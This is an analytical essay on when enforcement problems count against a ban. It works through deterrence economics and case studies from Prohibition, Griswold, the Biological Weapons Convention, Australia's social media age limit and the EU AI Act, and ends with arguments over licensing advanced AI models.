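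Adding up costs and benefits also ignores who bears them. A family whose house the police search by mistake gains nothing when the ban saves a stranger from a burned hand. Anyone who thinks that people have rights against such treatment will rule out some schemes before weighing costs and benefits, much as Schonsheck's filters would. The formula has no term for the value of condemning an act, so it leaves out what a non-instrumentalist values in a ban on murder. It also covers only one year, but a ban may slowly change a custom until few people miss what was banned, which would lower *B*.

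The numbers are mostly guesses, but they are useful for finding out what two people disagree about. If one expects *q* to be 0.3 and the other expects 0.8, police records from a similar town could help settle that. Evidence about policing won't resolve a disagreement about whether fireworks do more harm than good.

### The best feasible scheme or the likeliest one

Suppose the road checks are feasible, but the police chief dislikes them and the budget is tight. The councillors think there is a 0.3 probability that the town will adopt them and a 0.7 probability that it will use shed searches instead. The expected value of the ban, which is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, is 0.3 × 23 + 0.7 × (−12) = −1.5. The council should therefore vote no, even though a good enforcement scheme exists.

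The ban breaks even when the probability of road checks is 12/35, or about 0.34, so a modest change in that probability would reverse the decision. People who argue about bans seldom state such a probability, although much of their disagreement is probably about it.

Legislators can also make a ban wait for an effective enforcement plan, as the Dutch parliament did. If the town's ban takes effect only once the road checks are ready, the town gets 23 with probability 0.3 and otherwise has no ban, which is worth 0. The expected value rises from −1.5 to +6.9. The condition has to be strict, because officials who are eager for the ban may certify a poor plan as effective. If they approve shed searches half the time when the road checks aren't ready, the expected value falls to +2.7.

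### Professor Procrastinate and the legislator

Whether to assume the best scheme or the most likely one is a version of a well-known puzzle in ethics. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) describes a professor who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. Declining is better than that but worse than accepting and writing the review. Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith, published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made their own version the centre of a dispute in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986).

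Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform. Actualists think he ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), both sides can agree that he is able to write the review. They disagree about whether an act he could perform, but won't, affects what he should do now.

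The town's ban has the same structure. Passing it with road checks is like accepting and writing the review, passing it with shed searches is like accepting and not writing it, and leaving fireworks legal is like declining. A possibilist would tell a legislator to vote for the ban because she and her colleagues could adopt the road checks. An actualist would tell her to vote against it if they are going to adopt shed searches instead.

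Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib in 2024, similarly applies the dispute to government. Senator Bernie Sanders claimed that a $100 billion tax on Bill Gates would let the government end homelessness and provide everyone in the country with safe drinking water. Corcoran replied that, on Sanders's figures, the government could have ended homelessness with 1.7% of what it already spends in a year, but hasn't. He calls Sanders's reasoning possibilist and his own actualist. A government's record is a sensible starting point for estimating what it will do, but it isn't conclusive. One reader commented that the interstate highways would have been a good example on the other side, since the government did build them.

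The obvious objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. A friend who knew the professor well would surely advise him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts this, and replies that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what people tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Feldman's reply is good, but he concedes most of what matters in politics, because voters, columnists and campaigners are in the friend's position. They don't choose the enforcement scheme, so even on Feldman's view they should recommend whatever will turn out best given how the legislature will behave.

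Actualism, on the other hand, lets people off too easily. It excuses the professor from a duty because he is lazy, and it would let a legislator who intends to withhold money from the police oppose the ban on the ground that the police will have no money. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes Procrastinate as one of a group of cases of "apparent irrationality, irresponsibility, or bad faith". The legislator's fault seems to be of this kind, because she presents her own decision as a prediction. Possibilists can describe her position more exactly. She ought to pass the ban and fund it, and given that she won't fund it, she ought not to pass it. We can blame her for failing to do both and still hope that she votes against the ban.

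Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think that Procrastinate ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write, though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their explanation that he ought to say no because he wouldn't write the review if he said yes. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would be false, and he would have done everything he ought. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as adding that the right set of options to compare depends on which question one is asking. So it can be true that the council ought to reject the ban on its agenda and also that it ought to pass the ban and run road checks. A critic who makes the first claim and a defender who makes the second may not disagree.

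The blog post on chancy decisions objects that this works only if the future is certain. If the professor is merely very unlikely to write the review, then writing it doesn't change the fact that he was unlikely to, so his reason for declining remains. The post concludes that he ought simply to say no, though it would be nice if he said yes and then wrote the review.

Legislators are nearly always in this uncertain position. Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, propose that obligations depend on the probability that a person will follow through, because they think free choice requires an open future, in which there is not yet any fact about what someone would freely do. A legislator needs probabilities whether or not she accepts this view of free choice, because she can't know what her colleagues will do.

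Their examples also show why people's intuitions about such cases vary. A doctor can give a patient two injections, which cure him and are worth +10, or only the first, which harms him and is worth −10, or neither, which is worth 0. By expected value, she should start if she is more than 50% likely to give the second. Most people think she shouldn't start if the first injection alone would kill the patient, but that she should if he will die tomorrow anyway without treatment. In the town, if shed searches were only slightly worse than having no ban, say −1, the council would need a probability of road checks above about 0.04 to justify passing the ban. If they were worth −100, it would need a probability above about 0.81.

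It also matters who controls the second step. Nobody else can stop Procrastinate from writing, but a legislator has only one vote among many, and people who haven't yet been elected may control next year's budget. The philosopher Douglas Portmore defends securitism, the view that people should judge their options by what they can secure now. Those who hold such views tend to treat the parts of their own future that they can't secure like other people's choices. This approach seems best for a legislator. She can count on the road checks when she votes if the bill itself sets them up and pays for them, but if it leaves them to a later decision, she should estimate how likely they are.

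### Why harsher penalties cannot replace detection

So far *q* has been a guess. In practice it depends largely on what people who are tempted to break the ban expect to happen to them. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better by it than by using his time and money in some other way. For someone who cares only about the average result in money, the ban deters him when

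*p* × *f* > *g*

where *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish him, *f* is the penalty, and *g* is his gain. If a man would get €20 worth of pleasure from setting off one F2 firework, the Dutch fine of €225 deters him only if he thinks the chance of being caught is above about 9%. If the police catch one person in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed €2,000.

This suggests that a government could halve the number of police officers, double the fines and deter people just as well, while saving money, since officers cost money and fines cost society almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. But he doesn't think offenders are indifferent to risk. People with judicial experience commonly say that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity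 of the sentence, which on his theory means that offenders like taking risks. If so, cutting the number of officers and raising fines in this way would lead to more crime. He cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the American states, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. Comparisons between states are weak evidence about causes, though, and companies may not behave like burglars.

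A simpler limit on the shortcut is that nobody can pay more than they have. Lawyers call a person who can't pay what a court orders judgment proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would treat one that makes him liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only what it has.

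Fines for breaking a ban are also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose a company could gain $10 billion by training a forbidden AI model, and would then be worth $60 billion in all. A $30 billion fine deters it only if it thinks the chance of detection is above one in three. With a $60 billion fine, the threshold falls to one in six. It stays at one in six even if the fine is $600 billion, because the company still has only $60 billion to lose. Once a fine would take everything the company has, only better detection can increase deterrence. A company may weaken deterrence further by doing the forbidden work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

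This limit is less of a problem for a ban than for a rule that makes companies pay for the harm they cause. If the forbidden model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, a company under the liability rule expects to lose a thousandth of $60 billion, or $60 million, which is tiny compared with a gain of $10 billion. Under a ban, the company faces the penalty whenever the authorities find the training run, whether or not the model does harm.

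Shavell finds a similar difference between two kinds of liability. Under strict liability, people pay whenever they cause an accident, and under a negligence rule they pay only if they failed to take proper care. Suppose a man with $30,000 can cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5% by taking precautions that cost him the equivalent of $2,000. The precautions are worthwhile because they prevent $5,000 of expected harm. But he can lose at most $30,000, so under strict liability they save him only 5% of that, or $1,500, and he doesn't take them. Under the negligence rule, taking them removes his liability entirely, which saves him 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so he does. A ban likewise spares people who comply from any penalty, if the authorities make no mistakes.

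Shavell also considers several remedies, most of which work better for accidents than for deliberate violations. If the law makes a company buy liability insurance, the premium reflects the harm it may do. But insurance may make the company less careful if insurers can't observe how careful it is. Courts may also refuse to uphold a policy that covers conduct contrary to public policy, which presumably includes breaking a ban. A government can instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets before they take up a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may undesirably shut out parties with few assets. The requirement also wouldn't deter a company that is already worth $60 billion and still finds the violation profitable.

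Prison is a more promising remedy, because an executive may fear it even when any fine her company could pay would not deter her. But it is costly for society to impose, as Shavell notes. The punishment is also limited by the number of years she has left to live, and it deters only in proportion to the chance of being caught. If she is sure that nobody will find the training run, even a life sentence won't deter her.

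Better detection does not have this limit. With $60 billion at stake, a company that sees a one in ten chance of being caught will forgo any gain below $6 billion, and at one in five, any gain below $12 billion. Better detection therefore stops more of the banned activity. But hiring inspectors costs far more than raising the penalty in a statute, so a legislator who wants a higher *q* usually has to accept a higher *C*.

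## Five bans in which the rule and its enforcement can be compared

The fireworks town is imaginary, so this section uses five real bans to give some idea of how often a better enforcement scheme rescues a ban in practice. They cover alcohol, contraceptives, biological weapons, children's social media accounts and certain uses of AI. Enforcement of the last two has barely started, so any verdict on them is provisional.

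### American Prohibition

The United States wrote its alcohol ban in two documents, neither of which made drinking itself a crime. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution took effect in January 1920 and forbade making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking. The Volstead Act, which Congress had passed in October 1919 over President Woodrow Wilson's veto, added the definition, penalties and enforcement body that the amendment lacked. It counted any drink with half a percent of alcohol or more as intoxicating, and it gave enforcement to a unit of the Treasury that began with about 1,500 agents for a country of 106 million people.

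Nobody kept sales figures for illegal alcohol, so economists estimate consumption during Prohibition from other records. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how each measure was related to consumption in years with official figures, then used those relationships to infer consumption during Prohibition. By their estimate, drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It was almost the same just after repeal in 1933 as just before. If Americans would otherwise have gone on drinking as before, the ban prevented about 70% of drinking at first and 30–40% later.

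Even the lower figure may be too high. Drunkenness arrests depend on how keen the police are to make them, and cirrhosis deaths mainly reflect heavy drinking. Cirrhosis deaths had also begun to fall before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, a state-by-state study of death rates, credits constitutional Prohibition with a reduction of only about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

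Enforcing Prohibition did harm of its own. Industrial alcohol stayed legal, and the Treasury made manufacturers add poison, often methanol, to stop people drinking it. Bootleggers stole the alcohol and tried to remove the poison, but sometimes failed. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that repeal in a city was associated with an 11.6% fall in the death rate from accidents not involving cars, a category that includes poisonings. Some of this harm was specific to the scheme, since the Treasury could have relied on additives that taste foul and do not kill. But under any scheme, buyers would have had no good way to check what was in a bootlegger's bottle.

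Supporters of Prohibition blamed its failures on weak enforcement, with some reason. Agents were few and badly paid. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and Maryland never passed one. In January 1931, the summary of the report by President Herbert Hoover's Wickersham Commission opposed repeal and asked for more agents and money, although some commissioners wrote separately in favour of repeal. Opponents replied that Americans would not fund or tolerate the policing that the ban required.

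The answer depends partly on why drinking recovered. Miron offers three explanations for the small effect he found. People may have wanted alcohol almost regardless of its price, the ban may have made it more attractive, or the price may never have risen much because illegal sellers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations. He finds some support in the data for the last explanation. Illegal sellers pay no tax under any ban, so a better enforcement scheme could not have removed that advantage and could only have raised their other costs by catching them more often.

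In 1929 Congress tried a cheaper substitute for a larger force, raising the maximum penalty for a first offence to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but the ban was gone within five years. Nobody tried a force ten times the size, so the drys' claim remains untested. But for thirteen years Congress and many states declined to pay for one, which is good evidence that the scheme was not feasible. Finland adopted prohibition in 1919 and gave it up in 1932, which also suggests that the difficulty went beyond the Volstead Act.

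The complaint about beer was easier to settle, because the alcohol limit was set by statute and Congress could change it by an ordinary vote. Many Americans thought it absurd to treat beer like whisky, and in the spring of 1933 Congress raised the limit to 3.2% alcohol by weight. Beer was back on sale in many states months before the Eighteenth Amendment was repealed.

### *Griswold v. Connecticut*

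A Connecticut law dating from 1879 made it a crime for any person to use "any drug or article to prevent conception", in the U.S. Supreme Court's summary. Anyone who helped was liable as an accessory. The state did not prosecute couples, and drugstores sold contraceptives openly. In practice the law mostly kept birth control clinics closed.

Connecticut rarely enforced its ban on using contraceptives, which made the ban hard to challenge. Karst's *Griswold v. Connecticut* recounts two earlier attempts. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that a doctor could not assert his patients' rights for them. In 1961 a doctor and his patients sued together, and the Court dismissed the case, largely because Connecticut was not enforcing the law against anyone. Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood league, and Lee Buxton, a doctor at Yale, then opened a clinic in New Haven. Police arrested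 them within days, and a court fined each of them $100.

In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *Griswold v. Connecticut* by seven votes to two. Writing for the Court, Justice William O. Douglas asked whether the police should be allowed to search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms" for signs of contraceptive use, and called the very idea repulsive. Formally this is an objection to a way of enforcing the law, but Douglas used it against the law itself.

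Connecticut could have replied that it had just enforced its law by sending detectives to a clinic, without searching any bedrooms. If searches were the problem, the state could have promised never to make any.

The reply fails because of what the law forbade. The woman with the shed can get what she wants because fireworks travel by road before they reach her. Contraceptives also travel by road, but Connecticut had banned their use, and evidence of use has to come from the bedroom or from the people who were in it. Even the case against the clinic depended on patients saying that they had used what it gave them. The objection therefore applies to any serious attempt to enforce a ban on use.

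Douglas complained that the statute forbade use when the state could have regulated manufacture or sale, and so pursued its aim by the most destructive means. A ban on sales would need no evidence from bedrooms. But replacing a ban on use with a ban on sales changes what people may do, so it creates a new ban, not just a new way of enforcing the old one.

Dissenting from the 1961 dismissal, Justice John Marshall Harlan observed that the state could enforce the law without entering anyone's home. He objected that it made a married couple's intimate conduct a crime at all, for which they might have to account in court. Later cases support his view. In *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977), Justice William Brennan wrote that a total ban on sales might do even more damage to people's freedom to choose contraception than a ban on use, because it would be "more easily and less offensively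 enforced". A ban that the police could enforce at the pharmacy would have been an improvement if bedroom searches had been the only objection.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits nearly every state from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes, so a culture of anthrax that is legal in a vaccine laboratory may be illegal in an arsenal.

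The Biological Weapons Convention has almost no means of enforcement. Member states must pass their own laws against the weapons, and a state that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. The treaty has no inspectors. Its support office in Geneva has a staff of about four, while the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons has several hundred.

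The Soviet Union helped write the convention, was one of the three states with which others deposit their ratifications, and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The truth came out mostly through defectors, above all Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia then agreed to let American and British teams visit its sites, but the visits ended within a few years without reaching the main military laboratories. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme.

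Critics conclude that only honest states keep the convention. Defenders have usually answered that it lacks verification, and from 1995 to 2001 negotiators drafted a protocol to supply it through declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits, and investigations on demand. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

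The American objection has some merit. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and a stockpile can be regrown from a small sample, so inspectors have much less to count than they do with missiles. Iraq is the best test of intrusive inspection, because after the 1991 Gulf War the UN could send teams almost anywhere in the country. They still needed about four years to make Iraq admit that it had made biological weapons, and the most helpful clue was a large import of bacterial growth medium that its hospitals could not have needed. No ordinary state would accept inspectors with such powers. A weaker scheme would presumably have caught less, though it might still have caught something.

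Even if the critics are right that no feasible scheme would reliably find a hidden programme, this shared objection doesn't show that the ban is a mistake. Under the value model, a ban that costs almost nothing to run is worth having even if it prevents only a small share of a very large harm. Biological weapons are also of little military use to most states, so those that comply give up little. Harm caused by the ban itself might outweigh this, and the critics' best argument for such harm is that the ban may have given false reassurance. If the convention led Western governments to relax while the Soviet programme grew, it made them less safe.

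The record supports that argument only in part. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature, so the treaty did not disarm the United States. Western governments did take a long time to grasp the scale of the Soviet programme. But without a treaty that programme would have been legal, and Yeltsin would have had no violation to admit. No government today openly says that it has biological weapons or a right to them, and many have made them a crime at home. It is hard to say how much of that restraint comes from the convention and how much from revulsion at the weapons, since both have discouraged their use and possession for fifty years.

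### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, named ten platforms it thinks the law covers, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. Children and parents face no penalties, according to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), and children may still look at anything a platform shows without a login. Platforms choose how to check ages, but eSafety told them that asking users their age is not enough.

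The government has since doubled the original maximum fine of A$49.5 million. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* gives the new maximum as A$99 million, while its *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* gives A$109.2 million. The law sets fines in penalty units, and a recent rise in the value of a unit would explain the gap.

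eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, explains that reasonableness depends on everything a platform has done, and that the courts have the last word. A child with an account is therefore not proof of a breach. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked some 310,000 more by early March. These are accounts, not children, and one child may have had several, some of them long abandoned. eSafety warns against judging compliance by such totals. The same caution applies to Meta, which announced on 6 December 2026 that it had barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the ban's first year, as The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* reports.

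Surveys are more informative. In eSafety's study of children aged 10 to 15, the share with at least one restricted account fell from 52.4% just before the ban to 42.1% about three months after. The share who used a restricted platform, with or without an account, fell by only 4.4 points to 81.5%, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. If nothing else changed, the ban seems to have reduced the number of account holders by about a fifth and the number of users by about a twentieth.

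Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 436 adolescents before the ban and reached 408 of them three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. These trends suggest an effect, but the main analysis, which compared adolescents just below the age limit with those just above it, found no clear jump in use at 16. The study could easily have missed a ten-point drop in daily use caused by the ban, because Barnes and colleagues had planned for about 450 participants in order to detect a gap of 45 percentage points.

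#### Critics of the age checks

Much of the criticism concerns the age checks. Among children who still had accounts, 50.2% told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that it had misjudged their age. In March eSafety complained that some platforms were letting children repeat the same check until they passed, and inviting children who had already declared themselves under 16 to try for a different result.

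Communications Minister Anika Wells defended the law in October, saying, "The law is not failing – platforms are failing to comply with the law." She expects eSafety to take five platforms to court, and the government has given eSafety the power to demand documents and question employees. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, agrees in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that the law has not had a proper test. According to Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026), Louise Holly of the University of Geneva, who has no such interest, said the law was meant to change what platforms do, so children who stay on them have not failed to comply. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, concluded from the same evidence that "a simple ban is ineffective",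 according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*.

Woodward's conclusion goes beyond the data. Half the account holders never encountered the scheme, so its results are weak evidence of how one that reached them all would work. If platforms had checked those children and turned them away, the share with accounts might have fallen to about 21%. That is close to a best case, because stricter checks would give children a reason to learn workarounds such as VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Children made little use of these, but eSafety notes that they had little need to.

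Stephen Lloyd, the government's lawyer, was more careful than the minister. In November he told the High Court, Australia's highest court, that it was unclear whether weak technology or the platforms' failure to use it was to blame. If the platforms are at fault, the objection is scheme-specific, since fines can change what they do. If the technology cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, part of the objection is shared, because every scheme will either miss many children or demand documents from many adults. Both surveys have follow-ups around the end of 2026, which will be more informative if the platforms have begun checking everyone's age.

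About twice as many children use the restricted platforms as have accounts on them, so even a scheme that deleted every child's account would leave many children watching without one. This further limit comes from the law's definition, so no check can remove it. Watching without an account may be much safer if the harm comes from features that need one, such as recommendations built on a child's history. But if the harm comes from the hours spent, the ban would not address much of the problem.

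#### Critics of the age limit

Other critics would object even if every check worked perfectly. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Renee Jones, whose son was once a plaintiff against the law, said she was "fiercely afraid" of what social media does to the young but that the ban would leave them ignorant of how to handle it. Better age checks would make that problem worse. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues in the High Court that the law infringes the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. The government concedes some burden on that freedom but calls it modest. This is also a shared objection that grows as enforcement improves.

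Reddit, which has brought its own case, makes both kinds of criticism. It points to problems with age verification and says the government should have banned harmful features rather than accounts, according to HeadTopics' *Commonwealth defends teen social media ban in High Court against Reddit challenge*. Lloyd answered the two criticisms separately, saying that Reddit had offered no evidence of how many people the checks wrongly classed as children, and that milder measures, such as prompting users to log off after an hour, would protect children less. The judges have not yet ruled, and a win for Reddit would not necessarily settle whether age checks work.

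France's top court struck down a ban on social media use by under-15s in August 2026, months before it was due to take effect, according to *French Top Court Gets It Right, Strikes Down Social Media Ban* (Collings, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against such laws. Whatever the judges expected of age checks, they had no record of failure to go on. In Australia, 68.6% of parents supported the country's age limit before it took effect, and 68.1% supported it three months later, when most of their children were still on the platforms. These parents seem to have judged the limit separately from its enforcement.

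### The prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. They include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour so as to treat them worse in unrelated settings, and building face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use real-time face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and usually only with permission from a judge or an independent authority. That last rule is closer to a licence requirement than to a ban, in the terms used for fireworks.

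Article 5's bans applied for half a year before any regulator could punish a violation, although a person harmed by one could still go to court. Fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, became available only on 2 August 2025. Each member state had to choose its enforcing authorities by the same date, and many missed it. The European Commission published its guidelines on what the bans mean two days after the bans began to apply.

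In the first year, no authority announced a fine under Article 5. The best-known cases on its subject come from older laws. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from billions of online photographs, received fines of €20 million each from the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that European law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers there. The AI Act's ban on scraping does not change that, and a larger maximum fine would not either. The privacy group noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, in an attempt to replace a penalty the company can ignore with one its executives may not be able to ignore if they travel to Europe.

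Police use of face recognition has led to a dispute over definitions. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil-rights groups argued that this would break Article 5 of the EU AI Act. That depended partly on whether comparing camera images with a database shortly after the event counts as "real time". If a government can avoid the ban by waiting an hour before running the search, the fault is in the wording, and stricter enforcement would not fix it.

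Regulators also need the list to cover the practice they want to stop. When people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children around the start of 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 5 had no clause that plainly covered this, and members of the European Parliament pressed to add one.

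It is hard to establish whether companies changed their conduct anyway, because some of the clearest changes came too early. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would withdraw tools that claimed to infer emotions from faces. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, did not ban emotion recognition at work, so the ban can hardly have prompted either decision. Both companies had faced criticism that the methods were unreliable or unfair. The ban may still keep less scrupulous sellers out of the market, but nobody would notice the products they never launched.

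Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions by voice, but it may use similar software on its customers. A seller can therefore still offer the product for use on customers. This limit is sensible if the practice is banned because employees cannot easily refuse their employers, since customers are in a better position to refuse. But if the reason for the ban is that the software does not work, the limit is a loophole, because the software works no better on customers.

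### Where a better scheme would have helped

| Ban | Objections that a better scheme could answer | Objections that hold under every feasible scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Poisoned industrial alcohol; too few agents, if voters would have paid for more | Sellers who avoid tax; liquor that nobody inspects |
| Connecticut's ban on contraceptives | Searches of homes | Proof of use has to come from a couple's private life; the ban takes away their choice |
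| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections at all | Weapons work looks like medical research and is easy to hide |
| Australia's age limit | Platforms that never ask a user's age | Less political speech for children; some adults must show their age |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Missing authorities; fines that a foreign company ignores | Some companies have nothing in Europe to lose |

The table omits beer at 0.5% alcohol, logged-out viewing in Australia and "real time" in the AI Act because each case involves a fault in how the rule defines its terms.

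The right-hand column lists an enforcement problem for every ban, so having one is weak evidence against any particular ban. Enforcement problems were decisive against Connecticut's ban, which had hardly any benefit to outweigh them, and probably against Prohibition, under which drinkers gave up a good deal and illegal sellers thrived. The Biological Weapons Convention has perhaps the most serious enforcement problem of the five, but it is still easy to defend because honest states give up so little by complying.

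Defenders most often went wrong about the left-hand column. In 1925 supporters of Prohibition could fairly say in a pamphlet that nobody had tried strict enforcement. By 1932 the same claim was a weaker defence, because Congress had refused to fund strict enforcement for more than a decade. Wells's claim that the platforms are failing, not the law, is like the one made in 1925. It is reasonable about a scheme one year old, but it will become less so if the courts fine the platforms, the platforms check everyone's age, and four in five children are still on them.

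## Objections to licensing advanced AI models

The United States has never required a licence for general-purpose AI models, so critics of licensing have no record of failure to cite, unlike critics of Australia's age limit. They base their objections on how companies build AI models and on the effects of licences in other industries, such as drugs and radio. The substitution test also applies to these objections, because a licence requirement is a ban with a procedure for exceptions. A better scheme might change who needs a licence, who decides, or what an applicant has to show.

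### The steps of a licence

Suppose a company plans a training run above a legal compute threshold. It applies to a regulator and describes the model, the dangers it expects and its precautions against theft. After training, the regulator tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The regulator then grants or refuses a licence to release the model, or asks for more evidence. It may attach conditions, such as reporting accidents and applying again after a major update, and it can revoke the licence if the company breaks them. A company that goes ahead without a licence faces a penalty.

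Licensing proposals differ mostly over when a company needs permission. Most would require a licence only before release, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Some researchers, including several at OpenAI, want one before training as well, because a company could misuse a dangerous model, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. In 2023 US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body that would license companies on condition that they test their models before release, report accidents and submit to audits.

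In September 2025, the two senators introduced a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It includes some of the steps of a licence but not the central one.

| Step | A full licence | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compute threshold or a dangerous capability | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Application | The company describes the model and its precautions | The company joins an Energy Department programme and hands over code, training data and weights on request |
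| Tests | The regulator or an approved auditor looks for dangers | The department offers classified tests, including attempts to defeat the model's safeguards |
| Decision | The regulator grants or refuses permission | None; the company receives a report |
| Conditions | Binding | Recommendations only |
| Revocation | The regulator can withdraw the licence | None, but release is illegal for a company that stops cooperating |
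| Penalty | Fines, perhaps prison | At least $1 million for each day of violation |

Under S. 2938, a company could release a model the day after it failed every test, as long as the company had cooperated. The bill is not a licence requirement in the sense used for fireworks, because nobody needs permission. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agrees that the bill gives the Energy Department no real oversight, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to become an active one. That is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. But the bill does push in that direction, since it requires the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan within 360 days that recommends, among other things, "licensing requirements".

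The bill could also work as a licensing requirement without further legislation. It makes release illegal for a company that does not "participate" in the programme, but it neither defines participation nor sets a deadline for finishing the tests. A Secretary could decide that a company has not participated until the tests are finished, and then delay finishing them. The bill provides no new money for testing, so delays are likely even if the Secretary means well.

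The minimum fine is $365 million a year. The hypothetical company from earlier, which stood to gain $10 billion from a forbidden model, could pay that for 27 years before it lost money. But the bill sets no maximum, so a court could make the violation unprofitable much sooner.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan soon published a reply, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), which later critics have largely followed. Their argument has four steps:

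1. People who intend harm will not apply for a licence, so the government has to find unlicensed training, probably by watching data centres.
2. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the government has to watch more and more people.
3. A licence would therefore delay the spread of dangerous models by a few years at most.
4. Meanwhile it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which makes several risks worse.

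The first step is sound and applies to any ban. In support of the second, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They also cited Falcon, then one of the best open models, which its developers trained on 384 chips in 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the prices they list. They estimated the cost at under $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

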